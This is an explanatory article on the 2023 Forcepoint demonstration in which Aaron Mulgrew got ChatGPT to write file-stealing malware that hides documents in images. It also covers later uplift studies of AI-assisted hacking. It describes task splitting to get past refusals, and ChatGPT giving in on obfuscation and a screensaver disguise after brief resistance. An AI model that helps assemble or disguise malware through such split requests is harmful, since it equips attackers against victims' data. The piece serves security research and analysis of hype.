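# The Forcepoint ChatGPT malware demonstration of April 2023

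## What Mulgrew did and how he got past ChatGPT's refusals

In early April 2023, Aaron Mulgrew, a solutions architect at the security company Forcepoint, reported that he had used ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November, to make working malware that steals files. He said he wrote none of the code himself. ChatGPT wrote it in pieces, in response to requests that each looked harmless, and Mulgrew joined the pieces by hand. He then uploaded the program to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with dozens of antivirus scanners. After some revision, none of the scanners flagged it.

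Forcepoint published Mulgrew's account on its blog as *I built a Zero Day with undetectable exfiltration using only ChatGPT prompts*. Exfiltration means copying data out of a victim's computer or network without permission. A zero-day usually means a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, or an attack that exploits one, but Mulgrew's program did not use such a flaw. The post was out by 4 April, when Enterprise Security Tech published a short summary, *Using Only ChatGPT, a Beginner Successfully Created a Zero Day Attack* (2023).

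Mulgrew wanted to prove how easily a user could evade ChatGPT's guardrails, the training and filters that make a chatbot refuse harmful requests. He also wanted to prove how easily a user could create advanced malware without writing any code. A single success is enough to show that someone can evade a refusal, but whether malware is advanced is a matter of judgement. Mulgrew relied mostly on the scanner counts to show that his was.

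He presented himself as a beginner. He told the trade publication Dark Reading that week, in an article that also ran as CISO2CISO's *Researcher Tricks ChatGPT Into Building Undetectable Steganography Malware*, that his job did not involve writing malware or conducting penetration tests (authorised break-ins that check a client's defences). Looking at such things was "only a hobby". Forcepoint's staff biography, *Aaron Mulgrew*, says he worked with central government departments in Britain and abroad to secure their systems, and had more than five years of technical experience in "threat removal, steganography and cloud infrastructure protection". Steganography means hiding data inside an ordinary-looking file, such as an image. The biography is undated, so some of those years may fall after April 2023. Even so, he was a beginner only in the sense that he was new to writing malware. The program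 he chose to make hid data in images and sent it to a cloud service, and he knew both fields professionally.

### What the program did

Mulgrew wanted a program that worked from end to end, whereas many earlier demonstrations had only shown a chatbot producing a suspicious fragment of code. His program arrived on a Windows computer disguised as a screensaver and launched itself. It searched the disk for PDF and Word documents and for large image files already on the disk. It split the documents into pieces, hid the pieces inside images, and uploaded those images to an outside cloud drive account, where the attacker could extract the documents.

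The hiding step slightly alters the colour values that an image file stores for each pixel, so that they encode other data without any change that a person would notice. Each image can hold only a limited amount of data this way, so Mulgrew's first working version could steal only small documents. In his article *ChatGPT and its impact on cybersecurity*, he called it "relatively useless" because the documents most worth stealing would be larger. Several requests later, he had code that divided a long document among many images.

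Mulgrew's other design choices were meant to make the theft look like ordinary office activity. Employees' computers already hold images, and most companies let staff access the large cloud services. Mulgrew described his use of existing images as "living off the land", a security term for an attacker's use of what is already on the victim's machine. He made these choices himself, before or between his requests to ChatGPT.

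Mulgrew imagined using the program against specific high-value individuals who kept important documents on their own computers, so it did not need to spread between machines or work on thousands of them. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (Mercer and Watson, 2024), a briefing paper from the Alan Turing Institute, lists six functions of malware: delivery, gaining higher permissions on the machine, persistence and stealth, the payload (the part that does the harm), communication with the attacker, and resistance to analysis. Mulgrew's program had a means of delivery and a payload, and he put a good deal of effort into stealth. As far as the published descriptions show, it sent documents out but received no commands. The descriptions also include no attempt to gain higher permissions, which the program would hardly need to steal the user's own documents, since the user can already open them.

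The program was a proof of concept and had no victims. Knutsson reported for Fox News on 13 April, in *AI-created malware sends shockwaves through cybersecurity world* (2023), that Mulgrew had run it only in a private test. The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has an entry dated 6 April, *Researcher Uses ChatGPT to Create Undetectable Malware, Exposing AI Safeguard Flaws* (2023). It nevertheless classes the demonstration as an AI incident on the ground that it "directly led to harm". An AI system generated that reasoning, and the OECD disclaims it as an official view.

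### How the refusals failed

Mulgrew first asked ChatGPT for malware outright, and it refused. The technology site TechSpot reported that the refusal was on ethical grounds. He then asked instead for small pieces of helper code, one function at a time, and assembled them into the program himself.

This is task splitting, which means asking for something forbidden as a series of parts that each look harmless. It works because a chatbot that screens requests has little to go on besides their text, and each of Mulgrew's parts has lawful uses. Backup software searches a disk for documents, photographers and publishers hide ownership marks in pictures, and many office programs upload files to a cloud drive. A programmer might ask for code of each kind in ordinary work, and ChatGPT would be a poor coding assistant if it refused. The combination was malicious because it would run on somebody else's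 computer without permission, a fact that was in Mulgrew's plan but in none of the parts.

Mulgrew produced a complete and tested example of a method that was already public. Europol, the European Union's police agency, had published the results of a series of expert workshops on 27 March 2023, about a week before Forcepoint's post. Europol's *ChatGPT* (2023) states that the safeguards against malicious code "only work if the model understands what it is doing", and that a user could trivially bypass them by breaking a request into steps. It also cites a December 2022 demonstration in which the security company Check Point used ChatGPT to produce each stage of an infection, from the deceptive email to a program that takes an attacker's commands.

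Europol also described the automatic filter that OpenAI ran on text entered into the chatbot. It checked for sexual, hateful and violent content and for the promotion of self-harm, but not for malicious code. The refusal Mulgrew met therefore probably came from the model's training, in which human feedback had taught it to decline certain kinds of request. A model trained this way responds to how a request reads, and a request for a routine that finds large pictures does not read as harmful the way a request for "malware" does.

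Task splitting is harder to block than a jailbreak, which is a set of instructions meant to make a chatbot ignore its rules altogether. The best-known jailbreak of the period told ChatGPT to play a character who could "Do Anything Now". OpenAI quickly blocked it and users wrote new versions, but none of them worked when Europol's report went to press. A developer can train a model to recognise jailbreak text because it has no other purpose. The parts of a split task resemble ordinary programming requests, so OpenAI could not have refused them all without also refusing a large share of honest programmers.

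A chatbot can take account of earlier messages in the same conversation, and a model that did so carefully might notice that requests for file searching, concealment and uploading were suspicious in combination. Mulgrew's published remarks leave open whether he worked in one conversation or several, but they suggest that ChatGPT's willingness to help depended on the purpose he stated. TechSpot reported that ChatGPT resisted requests to obfuscate the code (disguise what it does), but that Mulgrew got his way after a few attempts. In the Dark Reading interview on CISO2CISO, he said that his requests had not explicitly mentioned avoiding detection and that ChatGPT had seemed to understand the aim anyway. The two reports are consistent if ChatGPT refused when the aim was plain and helped when Mulgrew left it unstated, though neither reporter put it that way. ChatGPT gave him step-by-step instructions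 for the screensaver disguise on request, without any workaround.

A user who splits a task has to know which parts the whole requires, ask for them in a sensible order, notice when one is wrong, and fit them together. TechSpot noted that Mulgrew picked a programming language he could debug by hand if necessary, but this precaution only helps a user who can debug. Mercer and Watson make the general point that the quality of a language model's output depends on the expertise of the person prompting it. Mulgrew, however, told Dark Reading that an attacker would need little more than a basic knowledge of how to write malware. His own case can't settle the question because he had more expertise than that.

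Real criminals later used much the same method. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (October 2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI had banned and linked to Russian-speaking criminals. When the model refused their direct requests for malicious programs, the users asked for what OpenAI calls "building-block code" and probably assembled it elsewhere. OpenAI conceded that such outputs were "not inherently malicious" until someone used them maliciously. It attributed the accounts to criminal groups partly because their users had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such groups. It also saw the same code recur across conversations. No single request contains this kind of information about the person and the project. Two and a half years after Mulgrew's test, splitting a task could still produce useful code, and OpenAI countered it by investigating accounts as much as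 by refusing requests.

### The test results

Mulgrew told Dark Reading that he took about four hours to get from his first request to a working program that no scanner on VirusTotal flagged. In his own article, he gave the time as "only a few hours". As he worded it in the interview, the four hours end with the clean scan, so they may not include his work on the screensaver.

In Mulgrew's article, 5 of 69 scanners flagged the first working version of the program. He asked ChatGPT for changes that reduced the number to two, and further changes reduced it to zero. Dark Reading's reporter gives the same counts but puts the total at 60 scanners. Mulgrew's 69 is the better figure to use, since he ran the scan and the technology site BGR repeats it. With either total, more than nine in ten scanners missed the program before he tried to lower the count.

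According to BGR, three scanners flagged the complete version, which could both get onto a computer and take documents off it. The more widely reported result of zero detections therefore applies to a program without its means of delivery. An attacker would have had to use the version that three scanners flagged, or revise it again.

How much a clean scan shows depends on how the scanners work. Signature-based detection looks for resemblance to code already known to be malicious, so it is more likely to miss new malware, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Behavioural detection looks at what a program does when it runs, so it can catch unfamiliar malware that, for example, opens hundreds of documents and sends data out. VirusTotal uses both kinds of scanner. Mulgrew wrote that, of the last two to flag his program, one was a sandbox, which runs a file in an isolated environment and monitors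 what it does, and the other examined the file without running it.

Mulgrew also ran the program on machines with two behavioural monitoring products, which Enterprise Security Tech calls "industry-leading" but does not name, and the documents still reached the cloud drive. This is better evidence than the VirusTotal count because the products were running during a live theft, but it is limited. Nobody else can repeat the test without the products' names and settings, and the summary does not report how many times Mulgrew tried it or whether either product raised an alert that a human analyst might have followed up. The summary's sequence of events suggests that he added the screensaver afterwards, so the test may not cover the complete program. Dark Reading's opening claim that signature-based and behaviour-based tools "won't be able to spot" the malware generalises too far from two unnamed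 products.

In a passage quoted by BGR, Mulgrew ended his post by estimating that the same work might have taken a team of five to ten malware developers a few weeks without a chatbot. This was a guess, since he had no such team to compare against. It is still the only figure in the case for uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. TechSpot also reported the estimate as Mulgrew's belief, alongside his own time of "only a few hours". Dark Reading's article suggests he may not have worked alone. It describes him as one of the malware's authors and says "Forcepoint researchers" asked for the screensaver.

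Mulgrew's bylined article and the reports in Dark Reading, BGR, TechSpot and Fox News refer only to ChatGPT, without specifying which model he used, and none of them includes a reply from OpenAI. In the spring of 2023 the free service ran on GPT-3.5, while paying subscribers had been able to choose the newer GPT-4 since March. OpenAI presented GPT-4 as less likely to comply with forbidden requests, so the demonstration is weaker evidence about the best safeguards of the time if Mulgrew used GPT-3.5. The choice of model would probably not change the conclusion about task splitting. Europol's experts had developed their criminal uses on GPT-3.5, and all of them still worked when the experts retried them on GPT-4.

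## How much of the attention was hype

Much of the coverage of Mulgrew's April 2023 demonstration focused on sweeping claims that the program was a zero-day, that nobody could detect it, that only governments could previously build such things, and that a novice had done in hours what would take a team weeks. Most of these claims were Mulgrew's own, and reporters exaggerated several of them.

### Zero-day

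NIST, the American standards agency, defines a *zero day attack* in its glossary as one that "exploits a previously unknown hardware, firmware, or software vulnerability". Attackers prize these flaws because they can exploit them even on a fully updated computer. Mulgrew's program did not need one, because it relied on someone opening the disguised screensaver. In the Dark Reading interview on CISO2CISO, Mulgrew said that ChatGPT "didn't uncover a new, novel exploit". He thought it significant that ChatGPT had worked out how to make the program less visible to existing detection tools.

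In his own article, Mulgrew declared the "Zero Day" ready once the code had passed the VirusTotal test. He seems to have meant malware that no scanner yet recognised. By that definition, much new malware would be a zero-day until scanners were updated to detect it. The standard meaning was well known in his field. In July 2021 he was writing for Deep Secure, a British security company, which two months later announced a "New Zero Day" that exploited a vulnerability in Microsoft's browser software.

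The looser usage misled people. TechSpot called the program a "zero-day exploit", and so did *Can ChatGPT write a novel code attack?* (l33tdawg, 2023), a post on a hacking conference's news site. The security firm Nisos (2023) wrote that novices had used ChatGPT to create "zero day vulnerabilities" within hours. Nisos may have been referring to Mulgrew, but he had neither found nor created a vulnerability.

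### Undetectable

Forcepoint's title described "undetectable exfiltration", a claim about how the documents leave the computer. Reporters usually cited the VirusTotal count as evidence, but that count measures whether scanners recognise the program itself.

VirusTotal has long warned against reading too much into its counts. In a complaint first written in 2007, VirusTotal (2012) explained that it runs command-line versions of the scanners, which may lack the behavioural analysis and firewalls of the desktop products. A product that misses a file on the website might therefore still stop it on an office computer. According to VirusTotal's current documentation, antivirus companies also often give their scanners on the site stronger heuristics (rules that flag suspicious traits without an exact match) than their commercial products have, so the site might detect a file that the commercial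 product would miss.

Randy Abrams, an independent security analyst, gives two more reasons for caution in *VirusTotal tips, tricks and myths* (2017). Some companies hide a detection from public scanning sites because malware authors use those sites to check their work. A few products also have most of the users, so the number of scanners that flag a file is a poor guide to how many people are protected. BGR did not name the three products that flagged Mulgrew's complete version, so they could be among the most widely used or the least.

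The low counts also reflect the program's newness, since signature-based scanners had no earlier sample to match it against. Abrams describes a malicious file that 3 of 39 scanners on another scanning service flagged on 5 June 2017. Four days later, 34 of 61 scanners on VirusTotal flagged it. The two services run different scanners, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the file's initial detection rate of about 8 per cent is close to the rate for Mulgrew's first version, which 5 of 69 scanners flagged (about 7 per cent). One example can't establish a normal rate, but it does show that new malware could get past most scanners years before ChatGPT existed.

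The number of scanners that flag a file can also change from day to day. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, took 14,423 files that were new to VirusTotal and had 65 scanners re-examine them daily for more than a year. More than half of the changes in verdict were reversed the next day. Some groups of scanners gave highly correlated or even identical verdicts, so the results from Mulgrew's 69 scanners were not all independent. Mulgrew relied on one day's scan, but so did 104 of the 115 academic papers that Zhu and colleagues surveyed.

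Whether a file counts as malware depends on how many scanners must flag it. Zhu and colleagues found that fifty of the papers they surveyed counted a file as malicious if even one scanner flagged it, a threshold they consider poor. By that rule, Mulgrew's complete program would have counted as malware, and only the version without its means of delivery would have passed.

An attacker who tests malware on VirusTotal also risks exposing it. VirusTotal's *How it works* explains that the site shares results with antivirus companies, which use them to improve their products, and may share the files themselves with paying customers. Malware that goes undetected when it is uploaded may be detected soon afterward.

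Mulgrew's test against two behavioural monitoring products avoids most of these problems, but too few details were published to justify calling the malware "undetectable". Malware also did not evade detection just because ChatGPT wrote it. Trellix, another security company, found in several of its own tests that ChatGPT's malware either did not work or was detected immediately by Trellix's products.

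The claim about exfiltration is better supported. In Kaspersky's *Steganography* (2017), the Russian antivirus company conceded that the industry had no reliable way to detect data stolen by hiding it in images. Securelist's *Steganography in contemporary cyberattacks*, a technical article by Kaspersky researchers, describes statistical tests that do find hidden data. One counts the pixels of each shade in pairs of almost identical shades. The two counts usually differ noticeably in an untouched photograph, but hidden data tends to even them out. Another test estimated that hidden text filled 44 per cent of a sample image, somewhat less than the true figure. The main obstacle was that companies handled too many images to run such tests on all of them. So "hard to detect at scale" would have been a fair description in 2017, and probably in 2023. However, the difficulty comes from steganography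 and would have been the same if Mulgrew had written the code by hand.

### Nation-state

Ordinary criminals had used steganography for years before Mulgrew, in *I built a Zero Day with undetectable exfiltration using only ChatGPT prompts*, listed it among techniques that had "previously been reserved for nation state attackers". Kaspersky reported in August 2017 that "regular cybercriminals" were actively adopting it, and named several Trojans (malware disguised as something harmless) that mostly targeted banks and their customers. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists the banking malware IcedID and the ransomware ProLock and Diavol, all from before 2023.

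Those three programs hid their own code in images, whereas Mulgrew's hid stolen documents. MITRE's examples of hiding stolen data include Duqu, Leviathan and RDAT, all associated with espionage, so Mulgrew was closer to the truth on this narrower point. But criminals had already hidden stolen data in images too. Sucuri (2016), a company that cleans up hacked websites, found a long list of stolen card numbers inside a product picture on an online shop. The picture was public, so the thief could collect the numbers by downloading it. The method was cruder than Mulgrew's, because the thief had added the numbers after the picture's own data. Kaspersky's researchers would not strictly call that steganography, but it worked. Cameron (2018), in *Hackers’ Latest Weapon*, describes large-scale attacks of this kind on shops that used the same e-commerce software.

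Forcepoint's marketing piece *Stopping Pictures from Hiding a Thousand Words—or Worse* calls steganography, the technique used in the demonstration, "relatively easy to do". When Mulgrew asked ChatGPT for the hiding step, it first pointed him to code already freely available online.

He also claimed, in a passage quoted by BGR, that only governments had been capable of an "end to end very advanced attack" of this kind. That is harder to check because "very advanced" has no agreed meaning, but the criminals behind the banking Trojans could have done everything in the published descriptions.

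### Novice

Mulgrew was new to writing malware, so "novice" was partly accurate, but he had professional knowledge and could interpret the scan results. When five scanners flagged the first version, he formed a theory about which part of the program had triggered them and asked ChatGPT to change it. He then considered how each of the last two scanners worked before asking for further changes. A real beginner with the same results might not have known what to ask for next.

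In February 2023, Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who had experience writing malware, had argued in MalwareTech's *A Realistic Look at Implications of ChatGPT for Cybercrime* that this kind of knowledge was the whole difficulty. He found that ChatGPT could sometimes write a rudimentary version of one component but lost track when he tried to combine several. He asked it for a program to steal the small files that keep people logged in to websites. The program looked in the wrong place, misread the file format and had no way to send anything to an attacker. He spotted these faults because he could read code and knew how the browser stored its data. Someone who needed ChatGPT to write the program would probably not know why it failed. ChatGPT also gave different code each time he asked, which made the pieces harder to debug and fit together.

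Hutchins also objected that such a person would not need ChatGPT. Thousands of malware examples could be found with a web search, and criminals sold custom development on open hacking forums. He mocked the idea of an attacker who is skilled at designing malware but cannot code at all or use Google.

Hutchins had called ChatGPT "far from capable of building a fully functional piece of malware". By April, Mulgrew had a functional program made entirely of ChatGPT's code, and he said that combining the pieces was "surprisingly easy". Hutchins was therefore too pessimistic about what a knowledgeable user could get from the chatbot. But Mulgrew did the planning, joining and testing himself, so his success does not refute Hutchins's main point that people without such knowledge would get stuck. Testing that point requires people who lack the knowledge, as in later controlled experiments.

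Mulgrew and Hutchins also drew opposite conclusions from the variation in ChatGPT's code. Mulgrew told Dark Reading that ChatGPT would almost certainly write different code for similar requests, so an attacker could easily produce new variants. This is a reasonable reply to the point about ready-made malware, since scanners are more likely to detect a program that anyone can download. Hutchins had anticipated a similar argument when he criticized another company's ChatGPT demonstration. Criminals could already buy "crypting services", which disguise existing malware from antivirus products, and he considered these far better than anything ChatGPT offered. Mulgrew's test did not compare ChatGPT with these services.

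### Weeks of work

If Mulgrew's "few weeks" for a team of 5 to 10 developers means three 40-hour weeks, the team would do 600 to 1,200 hours of labour, or 150 to 300 times Mulgrew's four hours. Because the developers would work at the same time, they would finish in 120 working hours, which is 30 times as long as Mulgrew's four.

All of these figures depend on the size of an imaginary team. If one competent programmer, using the same freely available code for the hiding step, could have built the program in a 40-hour week, the saving would be tenfold. If two eight-hour days were enough, it would be fourfold. Mulgrew's test can't show which of these figures is closest to the truth.

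His claim to be a novice also weakens his estimate, because someone who has never built malware professionally is poorly placed to judge how long professionals need. The comparison isn't quite equal either, because he allowed his imagined developers time to "evade all detection based vendors", while three scanners flagged his own complete version.

### How the claims spread

Forcepoint had a commercial reason to publicise the demonstration. In June 2021 it agreed to buy Deep Secure, the company Mulgrew was writing for that summer (Deep Secure, 2021), partly for its content disarm and reconstruction technology. This technology rebuilds incoming files so that anything hidden inside them is lost, and Forcepoint markets it as a defence against images with hidden data. The demonstration was good advertising for this product because it showed a program evading detection and sending documents out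 hidden in images.

That interest helps explain why Mulgrew chose steganography and described the result so grandly. Hutchins had already complained that security companies' marketing teams were inventing problems for ChatGPT to solve. The interest does not refute the scan results, however, and Forcepoint's rivals had interests too. Trellix's finding that its own products caught ChatGPT's malware was also good publicity.

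Reporters then removed qualifications. BGR called the program "incredible" and the results "mind-blowing", but reported that three products detected the complete version. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT just created malware, and that’s seriously scary* left out the three detections and described the malware as "able to evade all detection-based vendors". That wording closely follows Mulgrew's estimate of what would take a team of developers weeks to achieve, but Digital Trends stated it as a fact about his program. It also called the program "as sophisticated as any nation-state attacks". Neither article includes an assessment of the program by anyone outside Forcepoint.

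On 7 April, Android Authority's *A novice just used ChatGPT to create terrifyingly sophisticated malware* (2023) repeated the story, citing Digital Trends. The following week Fox News described the program as "undetectable" and "as sophisticated as any nation-state malware". Everything in all four versions of the story came from one man's account of his own test, but a reader who saw them all might have taken them for separate confirmations.

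The exaggeration also appeared in the OECD's incident monitor, a public record of AI failures. Its AI-generated explanation for labelling the demonstration an incident described the harm as "cybercrime and malware deployment", though there had been no victim.

The label "incident" does not fit the OECD's own definitions. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written partly to guide the monitor, defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" such harm, and the definition expressly includes near misses. Mulgrew's private test was at most a hazard. It would have been an incident if someone had used his program to steal a company's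 documents, because the financial damage would have counted as harm to property.

The monitor's method may explain the mistake. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the system classifies the news articles about an event and gives the event the most common label among them. If most of the articles about Mulgrew's program read as though it had already caused damage, the monitor would have labeled the event an incident.

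## Controlled experiments on whether AI helps unskilled attackers

Mulgrew never tried to build the malware without ChatGPT, so his demonstration could not show what he would have managed on his own. He might have finished anyway, given what he already knew, and his estimate of the time a team would have needed was a guess.

An experiment can use a comparison group instead of a guess about how people would have done without AI. Researchers give everyone the same task and randomly choose who may use AI. The two groups should then be about equally able on average, so if one does better by more than chance would explain, the AI is the likely cause. The difference in their performance is the uplift. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe such studies as measuring how access to AI affects people's performance relative to a control group. They call the term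 "human uplift" a misnomer because some of the studies find no improvement.

The tools the control group is allowed to use also matter. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) count only the gain "beyond what conventional tools already enable" as harmful uplift. This definition accounts for Hutchins's objection that a novice could find malware with a web search, because a chatbot gives that novice uplift only if it provides something the search would not.

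AI could also increase the number of attacks without making anyone better at them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "volume uplift" as the number of attempted attacks with AI (attackers times attempts per attacker) divided by the number without it. If AI doubled the number of attackers and each made three times as many attempts, the volume uplift would be six, even if the success rate stayed the same. In the paper's models, which are calculations and not observations, some of the largest increases are in phishing by the least capable attackers, while the number of espionage attacks by the most capable falls.

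### RAND's trial with chatbots

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned a randomised trial from the research organisation RAND. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, report that 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Only half had access to AI. Some participants were novices and others had technical backgrounds, including a few with some background in cybersecurity. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used the models as chatbots, so they had to carry out the advice themselves.

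The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. They formed three attack chains, each a sequence of steps from the start of an attack to its end. Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without AI, so their completion rates reveal little about how much AI helps.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues report that their estimates of AI's effect on completing the chains were generally not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could plausibly have produced differences of that size. An 18-point gain might not be significant because the groups were small. If half of the participants were novices, about 39 of them would have had AI and 39 would not, and the margin of error on the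 difference between those groups would be roughly 20 points either way. The 13-point gap between the novices' gain and the technical participants' gain is even less certain, because it compares two uncertain differences.

The trial was too small to distinguish a moderate benefit from none, so its result does not show that AI makes no difference. Its 157 participants were still more than usual. The median was 110 in the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with the people who ran them.

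Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These differences were not statistically significant either. Participants were randomly assigned to use AI, but the comparison includes only those who finished, which could bias it. If AI helped some slower novices finish who would otherwise have given up, their times would slow the AI group's result, and the true speedup would be larger than 2.2 times. If AI mainly kept the most able novices from giving up, the true speedup would be smaller.

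AI helped the novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it helped them throughout the attack. This may still matter to defenders, because a chatbot that gets more people through the first steps could increase the number of would-be attackers, even if most of them fail later.

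### Progress measured step by step

A study that counts steps can detect help that falls short of a complete attack. *Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to low-skill attackers. "Script kiddie" is security slang for someone who relies on attack programs that other people wrote. The researchers designed eight tasks that such a person might realistically attempt, had experts check that each step was feasible, and tested ten models from four families. Most of the models produced functionally complete code.

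They then recruited 38 novices, who made 101 attempts at the tasks, some with code from a language model and some with only the internet. With the code, participants got 0.88 of a step further on average. The 95 per cent confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.16 to 1.71 steps. Because the interval excludes zero, this is better evidence of uplift than RAND's completion rates, but the true benefit could be anywhere from trivial to nearly two steps.

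A second analysis, which calculated an effect for each task and then combined the eight, was inconclusive. It estimated a 59 per cent chance (interval 46 to 72 per cent) that a randomly chosen result from the group with code would beat one from the group without it, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. Che and colleagues think eight tasks were too few for this method. The group with code did complete more steps in seven of the eight tasks. If the code had no effect and each group were equally likely to do better on any task, a result at least that favourable would occur about once in 28 tries. This is suggestive, but the same people attempted several tasks, so the results were not fully independent.

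Weaker participants gained the most. Among people who completed tasks in both settings, those below the 60th percentile closed 47 per cent of the gap to the top performers on average. RAND's trial also found a larger gain for novices. Some of the weaker participants' gain may be a statistical artefact, because people who do badly on one occasion tend to do better on the next, whatever help they get. If the researchers identified weak performers by their scores without the code, some of them would have improved anyway.

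The study also divided each task into feasible steps, which did part of the novices' work for them. Mulgrew did that planning himself, and Hutchins expected beginners to fail at it. *Script Kiddie Uplift* therefore shows only that generated code helps novices follow a plan somebody else has made.

### RAND's retest with a coding agent

RAND soon got a very different result when it gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, published in June 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues reported that Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had eight hours, and almost all failed at the harder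 challenges.

The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful hacking knowledge and intervened only when a process froze. One model built on progress another model had already made on a target, which saved time and money. But even if the true cost were several times higher, it would be small compared with the cost of learning to do the work.

A chatbot's user has to run the code, recognise an error, describe it and judge whether the next suggestion makes sense. An agent does much of this checking itself, while the user supplies a goal and a computer. A test of uplift with an agent therefore mainly measures how much hacking skill the user can do without, rather than how much better the user becomes at hacking.

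Evidence from hacking contests supports the same conclusion. Tang (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, found that agents which directed their own prompting avoided a bottleneck that arose when people did it. The agents beat most human teams and came second overall. According to CyLab Security Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* (2026), students who returned to compete after AI tools became widespread improved at nearly half the rate of those who had returned earlier. Many things besides AI may have changed between the two groups, but the academy concludes that a student can now "get the right answer without building the skill". Lacking the skill is a problem in education, but it does not stop an attacker who can get the answer from AI.

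RAND's retest, however, included no novices. The researchers know what a successful attack looks like, and they dealt with the frozen processes. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some non-technical people may find Claude Code daunting to install and run, but they expect this barrier to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can explain how. A randomised trial that gave novices agents would measure how many of them could install and run one. Much of the research published since June has instead tested agents working alone. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (October 2026) defines "help" as "autonomous task performance, not an improvement in human performance".

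### Passive targets and real networks

RAND's challenges were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system and proves it by retrieving a hidden piece of text. The player knows a way in exists. Nobody is watching for suspicious activity, so the player can try again after a clumsy attempt. In a company, the same attempt might trigger an alert, after which staff could disconnect the machine, close the account or fix the flaw. Success in an exercise therefore overstates the chance of success against a defended network. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) had already criticised researchers for treating completed test tasks as direct evidence of risk.

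Sperisen and colleagues draw the same lesson from their result and call for tests with defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They note that these tests would cost more and that the results would depend on the defenders' skill. Tests with only an attacker also leave out any help AI may give defenders. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) instead used a contest in which AI agents attack and defend at the same time. It found few earlier evaluations that put agents under live pressure while requiring them to keep their own services running.

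The overstatement has limits, because attackers can choose among many targets, and some are neglected. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they cannot already. The same month, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* that a novice had breached 14 companies.

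Agents have also begun to succeed against harder targets. In December 2026, AISI said that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without human help. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains that AISI had hardened the network and had not planted a path for the attacker to find. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, names the models as GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra and calls the network the most difficult that AISI had built. This answers the objection that exercises guarantee a way in, but a simulation still has no staff whose jobs depend on noticing the intruder.

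### Why the results differ

RAND's trial and *Script Kiddie Uplift* used models of about the same age, and both tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their results differ mainly because they measured different things. A person has to succeed at every step to complete an attack, so small gains at each step can be hard to detect in the completion rate. If an attack has six steps and a novice has a 60 per cent chance at each, the chance of completing it is about 5 per cent. If AI raises the chance at each step to 70 per cent, the chance of completion rises to only about 12 per cent, and a trial with a few dozen novices in each group would probably miss the change. A capable agent might reach 95 per cent at each step, which would raise the chance of completion to about 74 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how AI can give novices real help with single steps while almost none complete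 an attack, and how a further improvement can then seem sudden.

Like the trial, the retest measured complete attacks, but it used a different form of AI and newer models. RAND's results alone can't show how much each change contributed, though there is evidence that both matter. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues that speed and extra tooling can give an attacker uplift even when the defender has the same model. The security company Forescout made a similar switch, according to Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* It first tested whether someone with limited experience could find and exploit flaws by chatting with a model, then repeated the test with agents about a year later. Some public models could now do the work without elaborate prompting, but false positives were common and only a few models handled the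 harder tasks well. RAND's clean sweep may therefore be more typical of the best agents than of agents in general.

Much of this is probably due to the age of the models. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cybersecurity tasks the leading models can complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. AISI measures length by the time a human expert needs. RAND dates the chatbots in its trial to August 2025 and the capabilities in its retest to April 2026. At AISI's rate, the length of tasks the models could complete would have more than tripled in those eight months.

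In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined participants' conversations with mid-2025 models in a similar biology trial. They found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, while a 2026 model corrected errors of this kind. The novices' failure with the older models is therefore little evidence of how they would do with a better one. One expert complained to Paskov and colleagues that people often fail to distinguish how well users do with AI now from how well they would do after a few more years of practice. The delay was much shorter in RAND's case, since an agent that could solve all of the challenges was already on sale when RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026.

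### Guardrails since 2023

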